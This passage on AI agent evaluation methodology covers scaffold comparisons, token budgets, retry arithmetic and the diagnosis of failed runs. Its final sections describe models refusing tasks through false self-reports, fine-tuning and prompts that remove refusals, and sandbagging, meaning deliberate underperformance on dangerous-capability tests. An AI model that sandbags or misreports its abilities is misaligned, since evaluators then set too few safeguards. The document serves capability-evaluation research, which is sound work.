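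In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, the independent researcher Jason Starace tested five models with all three designs. GAIA's questions, written for general assistants, require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. The experiment used 53 questions from Level 1, the easiest, and 86 from Level 2, with three attempts at each. The table gives the share of correct attempts at Level 2, excluding runs that a software defect cut short.

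| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 51% | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 74% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 84% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69% | 75% | 86% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 78% | 82% |

The largest gap is 28 points, for Opus 4.7, leaving out runs that were interrupted by an error. It falls to 14 points if those runs count as failures. The interruptions affected some runs of the Claude models in the two scaffolds with planners, where Anthropic's service returned an error code that its software library could not read. The error occurred after the scaffold had removed older tool calls from the history, so it probably affected long runs most. If those runs were also on the harder questions, leaving them out makes the two scaffolds look better than they are, and the fair figure is between 14 and 28 points.

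Some of the gap may come from differences in tools rather than the design of the loop. The ReAct scaffold had a web browser instead of the search tool the others had, and it had no text editor. Only the two scaffolds with planners had identical tools. Opus 4.7's scores on those two differed by about 1 point, or by 4 if the interrupted runs count as failures. Haiku scored 26 points higher with planner-actor-rater, while Gemini scored 11 points higher with planner-then-executor. The design can therefore matter a great deal even when the tools are the same, but no single design suited every model.

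Starace turned off the models' hidden reasoning. A model that can already plan in its reasoning might gain less from a separate planner, so the gaps might differ with reasoning on.

According to the run records, agents at Level 2 made an average of 22 tool calls with ReAct, 9 with planner-actor-rater and 6 with planner-then-executor. When a tool call failed, agents still reached the right answer 38% of the time with ReAct, 57% with planner-actor-rater and 51% with planner-then-executor. The rater may have caught some of these errors, but the experiment did not test this. Starace also predicted that planning everything first would help most on questions with attached documents, but the results did not support this prediction.

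### Reports of large differences

Other comparisons have found gaps of similar size. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* cites a 2025 study by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 33% of SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 62.2% with more. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) lists several newer cases:

- Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of SWE-bench Pro in a standardised scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code.
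- On SWE-bench Verified, the choice of scaffold moved Kimi K2 Thinking's score by up to 15 points, compared with 11 for GPT-5.
- On a smaller version of that benchmark, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard reported a difference of nearly 48 points for a single model.

Such figures are difficult to interpret because most come from a single run of each combination, and scores vary even when nothing changes. Liu and Han cite a study in which ten runs of one unchanged set-up on SWE-bench Verified differed by up to 6 points.

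A scaffold may also be badly connected to the benchmark. In another study they cite, by Zheng and colleagues, the same model and scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. A tester who used the minimal connection would have blamed the model or the scaffold for a fault in the test setup.

### Comparisons of established scaffolds

Studies of widely used coding agents have mostly found much smaller differences. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 48% in Goose and 50% in both OpenCode and OpenHands. MiniMax M2.5 solved 38% in Goose and 46% in the other two. With 50 tasks, each worth 2 percentage points, most of these gaps could be due to chance.

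Token use differed much more. OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, although differences in how the programs count tokens may explain part of that gap. The scaffolds also failed in different ways. Goose tended to stop when stuck, while OpenHands more often submitted a wrong solution or ran out of turns.

Liu and Han repeated some runs with the same model and scaffold, a control that most earlier studies lacked. They tested seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and four of the models on most of the remaining tasks. The table gives the pass rates on this larger set, with both results where they repeated a run.

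| Model | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 93.4% | 93.1% | 95.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 82.9%, 84.3% | 82.7%, 80.9% | 82.7%, 84.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 70.1% | 79.3% | 78.2% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 66.6% | 71.5%, 70.3% | 69.7% |

No scaffold was consistently best. Claude Opus 5.5 scored about 2 points higher in Claude Code, its own company's scaffold, than in mini-SWE-agent or OpenCode, but the difference was not statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. On the 45 hardest tasks, the model solved 36 or 37 in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode.

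The DeepSeek results show why repeating a run is useful. In the first run, the three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of each other. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a difference that would have been statistically significant on that run alone. Over both runs, the difference was 1.8 points and not statistically significant.

Liu and Han also counted how many individual tasks changed from solved to failed or the reverse. Repeating a run changed the outcome of a median of 13% of the hardest tasks. Switching scaffolds also changed 13%, and switching models changed 26%.

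A tester can use such a figure to judge a difference. If two runs of n tasks disagree on a share f of them, and the disagreements are equally likely to go either way, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about

√(f / n)

For the 100 invented bugs and f = 0.13, this is √(0.13 / 100), or 3.6 percentage points. If a new scaffold raised the score from 55 to 60, the change could easily be due to chance. A gap would have to be about 7 points to be unlikely to arise by chance. In the same suite, the rise from 20 in chat to 55 as an agent is far too large to be chance, even if the two runs disagreed on half of the bugs.

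*Beyond Final Scores* (2026) reports a similar result for longer tasks in AI research. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2.7-Code each worked in Claude Code, in their own company's program and in OpenCode, and the models ranked in the same order in all three. Each model's best result from three attempts hardly varied between programs. The average varied more, especially for Kimi, which did better in its own company's program and in OpenCode than in Claude Code. A scaffold may therefore affect how reliably a model succeeds more than it affects the model's best result.

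### When the choice of scaffold matters

Some differences may be large and others small because moving from no tools to a working loop adds a lot, while switching between established scaffolds adds little unless the context window is too small.

The evidence for the first part is strong but indirect. The rise from 19.1% to 73.4% with a better connection and the 550B model's rise from 6.4% to over 50% show how much a broken loop can lower a score. But the poorer set-up in each case already had tools. To measure the effect of adding tools, a tester would run one model on the same tasks with the same token budget, once with tools and once without. The result would depend heavily on how much the tasks require files or running code.

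The results from Liu and Han support the second part, with some exceptions. Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds, probably because of a limit on the length of a single reply. When a reply reached the limit, Claude Code prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode did not. Of the 34 OpenCode runs that ended this way, 33 failed. Raising the limit seemed to help, but the improvement could be due to chance.

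Another exception has no known cause. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 27 of the 45 hardest tasks in both runs with OpenCode, but only 21 and 20 with mini-SWE-agent, an average gap of 14 percentage points. On the larger set of tasks, the two scaffolds were less than 2 points apart.

These exceptions are easy to miss when a study reports only averages. *MedicalHarness* separates the variation in scores into four parts, which correspond to this sum:

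score = overall average + model effect + scaffold effect + interaction + variation between runs

The interaction is the part that depends on the particular pairing of model and scaffold. Suppose model A solves 70% of its tasks in scaffold X and 60% in scaffold Y, while model B solves 60% in X and 70% in Y. Both scaffolds average 65%, so the scaffold effect is zero, yet each model scores 10 points higher in its better scaffold. The differences Liu and Han found are mostly of this type, so a tester cannot assume that a scaffold that suits one model will suit another.

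The reconciliation also needs a definition of "established" that does not depend on the score. Otherwise, anyone could explain away a large gap by calling the lower-scoring scaffold immature. A better test is to check the logs for runs that ended because the history overflowed, a reply reached its limit or the scaffold could not execute a tool call. If two scaffolds rarely fail in these ways and a repeated run still shows a large gap between them, the reconciliation is wrong for that model and task. The reconciliation fits software repair best, the work established coding agents were designed for. It fits the GAIA results less well, since Haiku and Gemini each scored very differently in two scaffolds with the same tools.

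### Do stronger models need less scaffolding?

A stronger model might plan, check its work and organise its notes without help, which would make an elaborate scaffold unnecessary. The planning results from Fan and colleagues suggest this, since a plan improved the weakest model's score but not the strongest's. Starace predicted the same pattern on GAIA but found it only on the easier questions, after he had removed the interrupted runs. On the harder questions, Opus had the largest gap of the three Claude models.

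Rodionov (2026), in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, tested the idea on ARC-AGI-3, a set of visual puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. Agents score higher for completing more levels and for using fewer actions relative to human players. A general agent, which also worked on mazes and command-line tasks, had files, a command line and Python. A specialised agent had a scaffold written for these games. The scaffold sorted observations by level and attempt, restarted lost games automatically and made the model keep a written description of how each game worked. It did not contain any game's rules or solutions.

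| Model and reasoning effort | General scaffold | Specialised scaffold | Difference in points | Share of the shortfall removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 27.6 | 53.2 | 25.6 | 35% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 50.5 | 71.1 | 20.7 | 42% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 70.8 | 92.2 | 21.4 | 73% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 89.6 | 97.9 | 8.3 | 79% |

In points, the specialised scaffold added least to the strongest model. But that model was already close to the maximum of 100 and had little left to gain. The last column takes this into account:

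share removed = (specialised score − general score) / (100 − general score)

By this measure, the specialised scaffold helped the strongest model most, removing about four-fifths of its remaining shortfall. Both measures are correct. Someone who wants the highest average score may care about the points, but the shortfall is the better measure for someone who needs an agent that almost never fails.

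One of the specialised features shows why a capable model might still benefit from them. The general agent already had instructions to restart after losing a game and otherwise avoid restarting. Rodionov moved this decision from the model to a simple script and left the rest of the agent almost unchanged. This closed between a third and three-fifths of the general agent's remaining gap to the specialised agent. The model already had the rule, but the script applied it more reliably. Some of the specialised agent's advantage may also come from more computing, since it cost almost seven times as much in the first row of the table and 1.7 times as much in the last.

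A larger comparison gives no clear answer either. *Harness-Bench* (2026) covers ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 tasks and reports the correlation between a model's average score and how much its success rate varied across scaffolds. With a passing mark of 0.8, the correlation was −0.73, so stronger models varied less. When only full marks counted, it was +0.16, which suggests no such trend.

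Two opposite effects could produce this mixture. A stronger model can make up for some missing parts of a scaffold, as Opus 5 did when it lost its editing tools. But a stronger model also loses more when the scaffold stops it early. In the 32,000-token window, context management added at least 45 points to Nemotron-3 550B's score and at most 15 to the 30B model's.

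## Choosing the compute budget and the number of attempts

In the invented bug suite, the agent fixed 55 bugs with a small token budget and 65 with a larger one. In the small-budget test, the scaffold stopped the agent before it had finished the other ten, and the tester counted them as failures. Some of the 35 bugs still unfixed after the larger test may also have failed because the budget ran out. To find out, the tester has to record whether each run succeeded and, if it did, how many tokens it had used by then.

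Readers of published scores often cannot tell whether a budget was too small. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, by McFadyen and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), lists 61 sources that describe how someone ran a benchmark, and 42 of them give no token limit.

### Drawing the curve

For run i, let sᵢ be 1 if the model ever submits a correct answer and 0 if it does not, and let κᵢ be the number of tokens it had used when it first did so. McFadyen and colleagues define the cumulative curve as

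Sᵢ(t) = sᵢ if κᵢ ≤ t, otherwise 0

S(t) = (1/N) × the sum of Sᵢ(t) over all N runs

A run that succeeds after 3 million tokens counts as a success at budgets of 3 million or more and as a failure at smaller ones. The tester can therefore use one set of long runs to calculate the score at every smaller budget, without repeating the test at each one.

The slope at the cap measures how fast the score was still rising when the test ended. If y is the score in percentage points,

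slope = (y(cap) − y(cap/2)) / log₁₀ 2

The result is in points per tenfold increase in tokens. McFadyen and colleagues call growth weak if it is below 1. In the bug suite, the curve might look like this:

| Token limit per bug (invented) | Bugs fixed | Slope at this limit |
|---|---|---|
| 250,000 | 4 | – |
| 500,000 | 20 | 53 |
| 1 million | 42 | 73 |
| 2 million | 55 | 43 |
| 4 million | 60 | 17 |
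| 8 million | 65 | 17 |

At 8 million tokens the slope is still 17, so 65 is a lower bound and a limit of 16 million would probably give a higher score. The slope is imprecise, with a standard error of about 7 points, because it depends on only five bugs.

The curve can never fall, because a run keeps its credit even if the model later replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. It is accurate for smaller budgets only if the agent would have worked the same way under a smaller limit. METR (2026) points out that someone who expects to work for a week plans differently from someone who has a day. An agent that knows it has 8 million tokens might use the first million to read the code, and would then look worse at 1 million than an agent that knew it had only 1 million. METR recommends telling agents their budget, but does not know how large this effect is.

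### What larger budgets added

McFadyen and colleagues tested six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five benchmarks. They ran each model on each task five times with feedback on whether its answers were correct and five times without. They added earlier AISI data on two cybersecurity benchmarks, which brought the total to twelve models, although no benchmark covered more than ten. All the models used the same simple scaffold, which summarised old steps when the history grew long and allowed up to 999 submissions per run.

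The table compares each benchmark's usual limit, or the top of its usual range, with the expanded limit. The gains are averages over the models and both conditions. Because the limits increased by very different factors, the last column divides each gain by log₁₀(expanded limit / usual limit).

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual limit | Expanded limit | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
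| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | about 9 |
| SWE-bench Pro (software repair) | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | about 1 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

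The two largest gains have spreads almost as large as the gains. On FrontierMath, each of the 12 tasks is worth 8.3 points, so an average gain of 11.7 points is less than one and a half tasks.

TerminalBench scores rose little because the limit rose by only about a third. Per tenfold increase in the limit, they rose almost as much as FrontierMath scores, and all six models were still improving at 10 million tokens. AISI's July 2026 post *More compute, more capability* reports a much larger gain, about 25% on TerminalBench and SWE-bench Pro, because it uses a different starting point, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens.

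On HealthBench, by contrast, multiplying the usual compute limit by more than 600 had almost no effect, even though that limit is tiny. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, but a model that gives medical advice cannot check its advice this way.

A flat curve can also come from the test's rules. McFadyen and colleagues ended a run when the model submitted three or more equivalent answers in a row. Without feedback, 92% to 100% of runs ended this way on every benchmark except TerminalBench, where 34% used up their tokens. Raising the token limit cannot help a run that ends because the model has settled on an answer, though a different prompt or scaffold might.

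For extra time to help, the model also has to keep working. *Long-Horizon Analog Design Bench* (2026) gave agents up to six hours to design electronic circuits. For one model, the last four hours added 10 points at maximum reasoning effort and 6 at the next setting, but nothing at high, medium or low effort. In every failed run at low effort, the model made its last change to the circuit within the first hour.

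Even where agents keep improving, the returns usually diminish. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) followed four agent systems from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. Their solutions improved over the whole range, but each tenfold increase eventually added less than the one before.

### How a fixed limit can hide progress

Suppose an old and a new model each fix 40 bugs with 1 million tokens, but with 8 million the old one fixes 45 and the new one fixes 65. A test limited to 1 million tokens would show no progress.

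To see what had improved in newer models, McFadyen and colleagues counted the tasks that each model solved in at least two runs. Newer models solved more such tasks on all six benchmarks in this analysis, solved them more consistently on five, and used fewer tokens to solve them on four. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving early, while most of the later ones kept improving at larger budgets. HealthBench was again the exception, with newer models scoring hardly any better at the largest budget.

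The July post shows how much the token limit matters in cybersecurity. About 8% of the tasks in AISI's set of short hacking exercises were solved only with a budget of at least 10 million tokens. The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network, would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

AISI also estimated each model's 80% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model has an 80% chance of completing. For the best current models, the horizon rose from roughly 2 hours at a limit of 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours at 50 million. The trend over the past year was about 60% steeper at the higher limit. For example, if the horizon doubled every eight months at the lower limit, it would double every five months at the higher one.

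This happens because long tasks need more tokens. In AISI's data on cybersecurity and software tasks, the number of tokens in the successful run that used the fewest grew roughly in proportion to the time a human needs, raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0. A task that takes a human ten times as long therefore needed about five to ten times as many tokens. A fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first, where newer models could show the most improvement.

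These results may not carry over to other fields. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an earlier post written with the security company Irregular, notes that METR's results suggest weaker gains on some software tasks. Newer models also did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

### The arithmetic of retries

A tester can also spend extra tokens on starting again. If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

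pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model has probability p of succeeding on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. For p = 0.2 and k = 10, this is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. The chance that all k attempts succeed, which researchers write as pass^k, is pᵏ, or about one in ten million for the same values.

A model that scores 20% on a benchmark may be more likely to solve some tasks than others. In the chat-mode test, the model fixed 20 of 100 bugs in the bug suite. Ten attempts would fix about 89 bugs if each had a 20% chance of being fixed on each attempt, but only 20 if the model always fixed the same 20 and never the others.

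Most models are somewhere in between. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) gives a formula for such cases, in which s is the average success rate and ρ is the correlation between attempts at the same task:

P(no success in n attempts) = B(α, β + n) / B(α, β)

α = s(1 − ρ)/ρ, β = (1 − s)(1 − ρ)/ρ

Here B is the beta function, a standard integral. With s = 0.2 and ρ = 0.5, the chance of success is 20% on the first attempt, 10% on the second if the first failed, and 7% on the third if both failed. The chance falls because each failure makes it more likely that the task is one the model cannot do. Ten attempts give a 46% chance of at least one success, or 64% if ρ = 0.25.

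To estimate pass@k without assuming that all tasks are alike, a tester can run each task n times, count its c successes and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

for that task, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. The benchmark's score is the average over all tasks.

### How much real retries help

Repeated runs agree much more often than independent ones would. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), Nguyen and Fithian calculated that METR's repeated runs of one model on one task would all have the same result about 60% of the time if the runs were independent and the chance of success depended only on the task's length. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that the actual figure was 83%.

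Some of this agreement arises because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Runs can also fail for a shared reason. Zhao's examples are common infrastructure and settings that make a model produce nearly the same output every time. A tester can reduce these shared causes by repairing the infrastructure or varying the prompt, but an impossible task will fail on every retry.

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave coding agents eight attempts at each job, which consisted of a chain of 20 requests. Depending on the model, a single attempt completed 39% to 67% of the chains on average. If attempts were independent and all chains were equally difficult, even a model with the lowest rate would complete 98% of the chains at least once in eight attempts. The best model completed 84% at least once, and 19 chains were never completed by any model.

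### Recognising the right answer

Pass@k counts a task as solved if any attempt is right, but a user has to know which attempt is right. If each answer has a 20% chance of being right, a user who picks one of ten at random is right 20% of the time, the same as with one attempt.

Now suppose the user checks the answers one by one and takes the first that passes. If the check accepts every correct answer and a share f of the wrong ones, the chance that an accepted answer is correct is

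p / (p + (1 − p)f)

With p = 0.2 and a good set of software tests that lets through 5% of faulty fixes, an accepted fix is correct 83% of the time. In a study by Kaddour and colleagues, an ordinary review by a second copy of the model let through 72% of faulty fixes. At that rate, even if the review accepted every correct fix, only 26% of accepted fixes would be correct, hardly better than the 20% for a single attempt.

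McFadyen and colleagues measured how much a perfect check of its answers helps a model. Allowing more than one submission per run raised the average score by between 6.4 points (on FrontierMath) and 17.3 points (on Humanity's Last Exam). The table separates runs in which the model was told whether each submission was correct from runs in which it received only a neutral acknowledgement.

| Benchmark | Gain with feedback | Gain without feedback |
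|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 25.2 | 9.3 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 16.0 | 12.7 |
| HealthBench Hard | 15.7 | 12.7 |
| TerminalBench 2.0 | 12.4 | 8.4 |
| FrontierMath | 7.5 | 5.3 |

Feedback made a statistically significant difference to eventual success only on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-bench Pro. On Humanity's Last Exam, models often submitted many short answers in a row, and it took 12 or 13 submissions to reach 90% of the gain. The researchers had removed the multiple-choice questions because a model that can keep guessing will eventually find the right option.

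The gains without feedback also depend on an answer key, although the model never saw it, because the researchers credited a run if any of its submissions was correct. When they scored only the first or the last submission, solve rates fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often gave a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. Solve rates did not drop on SWE-bench Pro, because models kept their correct fixes.

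Feedback helps most when the agent can learn from it. *FC-SWE* (2026) trained a software agent to use a record of its failed attempts, and stopped each task at the first success. The agent solved 41.7% of tasks in one attempt, 52.8% within two and 70.7% within eleven. The second attempt added 11 points, and the next nine added about 2 each on average.

### Who benefits from the best of many attempts

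Best-of-many scoring reflects what a real user could get from a model when the user can reliably check the attempts and failures have only minor consequences. A programmer with thorough tests can discard nine bad fixes and keep the good one. A mathematician can do the same with software that checks proofs. An attacker can see whether a break-in worked, although failed attempts may alert the defenders.

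Pass@k, which counts a task as solved if any of k attempts succeeds, overstates how useful a model is when the user cannot recognise the right answer. A patient given ten different diagnoses is not helped by one being correct if they cannot tell which one it is. Pass@k also overstates the usefulness of a model whose mistakes take effect at once, such as an agent that sends payments. For that kind of work, pass^k is more useful because it requires every attempt to succeed. On *Bank-World* (2026), a test of banking tasks, a Claude Opus model fully completed 17 of 25 tasks at least once in eight attempts, but only 6 of them every time.

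*FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar difference in auditing. The best model completed 69% of the tasks on a single attempt and 44% on all eight attempts. If it had had the same 69% chance on every task, it would have passed only about 5% of them all eight times. The model was therefore very reliable on some tasks and unreliable on others, which suits an employer who can find out which tasks it does reliably.

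Best-of-many scores can also hide differences between models. In *CausalDS* (2026), a test of causal reasoning in data analysis, GPT-6 Astra's results on one group of tasks hardly depended on the number of attempts. Two weaker models, GLM 5.3 and Qwen 3.6 35B, came close to Astra when one success in five attempts was enough, but their chance of succeeding on every attempt fell as the number of attempts grew. The group included yes-or-no questions, where five random guesses will include the right answer 97% of the time.

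### One long run or several short ones

With a fixed number of tokens, a tester can do one long run or several short ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared one run at the full limit with ten runs at a tenth of the limit each. Using ten short runs raised the share of Humanity's Last Exam questions with at least one correct answer from 42% to 61%, and the HealthBench score from 50% to 78%. On the other three benchmarks, the gain was only 3 to 6 points.

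Each short run also has to be long enough to make progress on the task. On Humanity's Last Exam, ten short runs did better than one long run once the total budget reached about 219,000 tokens. On SWE-bench Pro, they did better only once the total reached 23 to 30 million tokens, or more than 2 million per run. Newer models gained less from splitting the budget, and three of them did worse with it on FrontierMath, because they made better use of one long run. All these comparisons count a task as solved if any of the ten runs is right, so splitting helps less when the user can't reliably tell which answers are right.

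### Setting the budget

The cost per success is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. It is high at very small budgets because hardly any runs succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again as the failing runs use more tokens. The next table continues the bug example at an invented price of one dollar per million tokens. It assumes each successful run stops at the lowest limit at which it could succeed and each failed run uses its whole budget.

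| Token limit per bug (invented) | Bugs fixed | Total cost | Cost per fixed bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250,000 | 4 | $25 | $6.25 |
| 500,000 | 20 | $49 | $2.45 |
| 1 million | 42 | $89 | $2.12 |
| 2 million | 55 | $147 | $2.67 |
| 4 million | 60 | $237 | $3.95 |
| 8 million | 65 | $397 | $6.11 |

AISI recommends looking for the lowest point of this curve to avoid spending too much. In the example, that point is 1 million tokens, which is a sensible limit for a company that can't afford to fix all its bugs. But a tester who wants to know what the model can do would miss 23 bugs by stopping there. Raising the limit from 4 to 8 million tokens costs another $160 and fixes five more bugs, at $32 each. That is too much if a programmer would fix them for $20 each, but it may be worth paying to learn whether the model can fix them at all. The right limit also depends on which users the test is meant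 to represent.

When a model retries a task until it succeeds, the expected cost of a success is the cost of one attempt divided by its chance of success. If an attempt costs $2 and succeeds 20% of the time, a success costs $10 on average. This holds only for independent attempts at a single task. Retrying a task the model can never solve wastes money, so it is sensible to stop after a fixed number of failures.

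Large token limits can be affordable. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI's hacking runs cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. At that average, five runs on each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 per model. But success rose roughly with the logarithm of the tokens used, so the budget had to double for each further gain of the same size.

Repeated runs are also a less efficient way to make an average score precise than adding tasks. For n tasks with k runs each, the standard error of the average success rate is about

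√(s(1 − s)(1 + (k − 1)ρ) / (nk))

With s = 0.55 and ρ = 0.7, one run on each of 100 bugs gives a standard error of 5.0 points. Five runs on each bug reduce it to 4.3 points, while the same number of runs spread over 500 different bugs reduces it to 2.2. Repeats are worthwhile when the tester wants to know how reliable the model is on particular tasks. AISI has released optstop, a tool that continues testing where the results are uncertain and stops where they are precise.

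Before running the full test, the tester can run a random sample of tasks at the highest token limit they can afford and plot the score against the number of tokens allowed. If the curve flattens at 4 million tokens and few failed runs used up their budget, a limit of 4 million should be enough for the other tasks. The sample has to include the longest tasks, since those are the ones a low limit cuts off.

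## Finding out why a score is too low or too high

At the largest token budget, the agent in the invented bug suite left 35 of the 100 bugs unfixed. The score alone does not show whether it lacked the skill to fix them. Some runs may have failed because the test program crashed or the model refused the task. Some of the 65 fixes counted as successes may not work. To find out, the tester has to read the transcripts, which record the model's messages, its tool calls and their results.

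### Reading the failed runs

In its protocol for testing how well models can act on their own, METR asks evaluators to have someone read every run that scored below the maximum and work out why. The table lists six possible causes, roughly from easiest to hardest to rule out.

| Cause | What the transcript shows | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Broken environment or tool | Crashes, missing files, or a sensible fix that the grader rejects | Submit a correct fix by hand |
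| Misread instructions | Competent work on a different task | Describe the task more precisely and run it again |
| Refusal | The model declines, or claims to lack a tool that it has | Run a version of the model trained not to refuse |
| Early stopping | The model submits unchecked work with tokens to spare | Tell the model how many tokens remain and ask it to check its work |
| Deliberate underperformance | Often nothing unusual | Fine-tune the model on a few correct solutions to similar tasks |
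| Real inability | Serious attempts that fail, often on the same difficult idea | None; it is the likeliest explanation if the other tests change nothing |

If the agent fails to fix the calendar bug, the tester first applies a programmer's correct fix in the same environment. If the grader rejects that too, the environment is at fault and the failed run is no evidence about the model. If the grader accepts it, the tester looks at what the agent was trying to do. If the agent made the last day of the month easier to see instead of restoring it, it misread the bug report, and a clearer report should lead to a different attempt.

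An agent that understood the report may still refuse the task based on a false self-report, writing that it cannot edit files although it has an editing tool. Another agent may correct the shared routine but stop early, submitting its work without running the tests, so it never sees the crash on 32 January. A reminder to run the tests may be enough. A run that ended because it used up its tokens needs a higher token limit instead.

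A rerun can also succeed by luck. If the agent fixes a certain bug in three runs out of ten, a second attempt has a 30% chance of success even if the tester changes nothing. The tester should therefore also rerun some failed attempts without the change, and credit the change only with the successes beyond those that unchanged reruns produce. Large swings between identical runs can also indicate a fault. METR's example is an agent that scores 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 on a ten-point task, perhaps because the program sometimes crashes or the instructions can plausibly be read in two ways.

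### Failures that modest work would fix

METR's (2024) guidelines sort failures by how easily an evaluator could fix them. A spurious failure has an easy fix that would work on nearly any task. Examples are a software bug that cuts off the instructions, an ethical refusal, and an answer the agent submits without checking even though it has plenty of tokens left. A real failure has no obvious fix, as when a model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical idea or struggles to use something it read earlier.

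METR also describes trade-offs, where an easy fix for one task would cause problems on others. For example, an agent may check every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens. An instruction to check less would help on that task but could let errors through on others.

An attentive person with no special knowledge of the subject can spot and correct a spurious failure that comes from the model's habits. Such failures also recur, mostly in the same direction. For example, if a model always assumes tasks are easier than they are, a line in the prompt might correct the habit. If it sometimes overestimates the difficulty and sometimes underestimates it, it is misjudging the tasks, and METR would count that as a real failure.

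The evaluator first improves the prompts, tools and training on a set of practice tasks, then runs the test tasks, where they correct spurious failures but leave real ones alone. If they corrected real failures too, they could end up helping the model through each hard step and crediting it with work they did themselves. When a failure is a trade-off, the evaluator can either correct it on the test tasks too or fix it only on the practice tasks and accept the failures that remain.

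METR allows three ways to correct a spurious failure: repair the cause and rerun the task, patch over the failure and continue from that point, or count the run as a success. The last is the least convincing, because a model that refused to fix a bug might not have been able to fix it anyway. If 12 of the 35 failures in the bug suite were spurious, counting them all as successes would raise the score from 65 to 77. If the model passed only seven of them when rerun, the score would be 72, so 77 would be five points too high.

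METR called these guidelines "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses" and had not tested whether the categories behave as it expected. According to METR, the estimate will be too high if evaluators treat real failures as spurious, and it may be too low if they make the opposite mistake. A second person can catch some of these errors by sorting a sample of the runs without seeing the first person's labels.

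### Why developers test versions without refusals

For harmless tasks, a clearer prompt is often enough to overcome a refusal. In tests of dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computers, the developer has usually trained the model to refuse. Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 hacking exercises and solves eight of the ten it attempts. Its score is only 8%, mostly because of its refusals, and it might be able to solve many of the other 90.

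Refusals are also easy to remove. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) cites several studies in which fine-tuning on very little data undid a model's safety training. Anyone who downloads an open model or steals a closed one can do this. Users of a hosted model can't retrain it as freely, but they can look for prompts that get past its refusals. A developer therefore needs to know what the model could do if its refusals failed.

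For this reason, *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* recommends giving outside evaluators at least a "helpful-only" version, which follows requests without refusing, and leaving out the safeguards that operate while the model is in use. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied both the final model and a version it called "railfree". Tests of such a version help show what the model can do, while testing the released model with all its safeguards shows how much of that ability a user can reach.

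A model that never refuses may still not do its best. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) warn in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that training aimed only at explicit refusals could leave hidden underperformance in place. The transcript would then show what looks like an ordinary failed attempt.

### Can models sandbag, and do they?

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a capability test. The word also describes athletes who play below their ability to gain an advantage later. In tests of dangerous abilities, sandbagging could lead a developer to release a model with too few safeguards.

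Models can deliberately underperform when told to. In 2024, van der Weij and colleagues showed that leading models of the time could do badly on tests of dangerous capabilities while keeping their general performance, according to *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026). *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), an article from the law firm CMS, reports that AISI has since found that models can sometimes underperform strategically when prompted to. Researchers can also train models to underperform, and several experiments on detecting underperformance rely on this.

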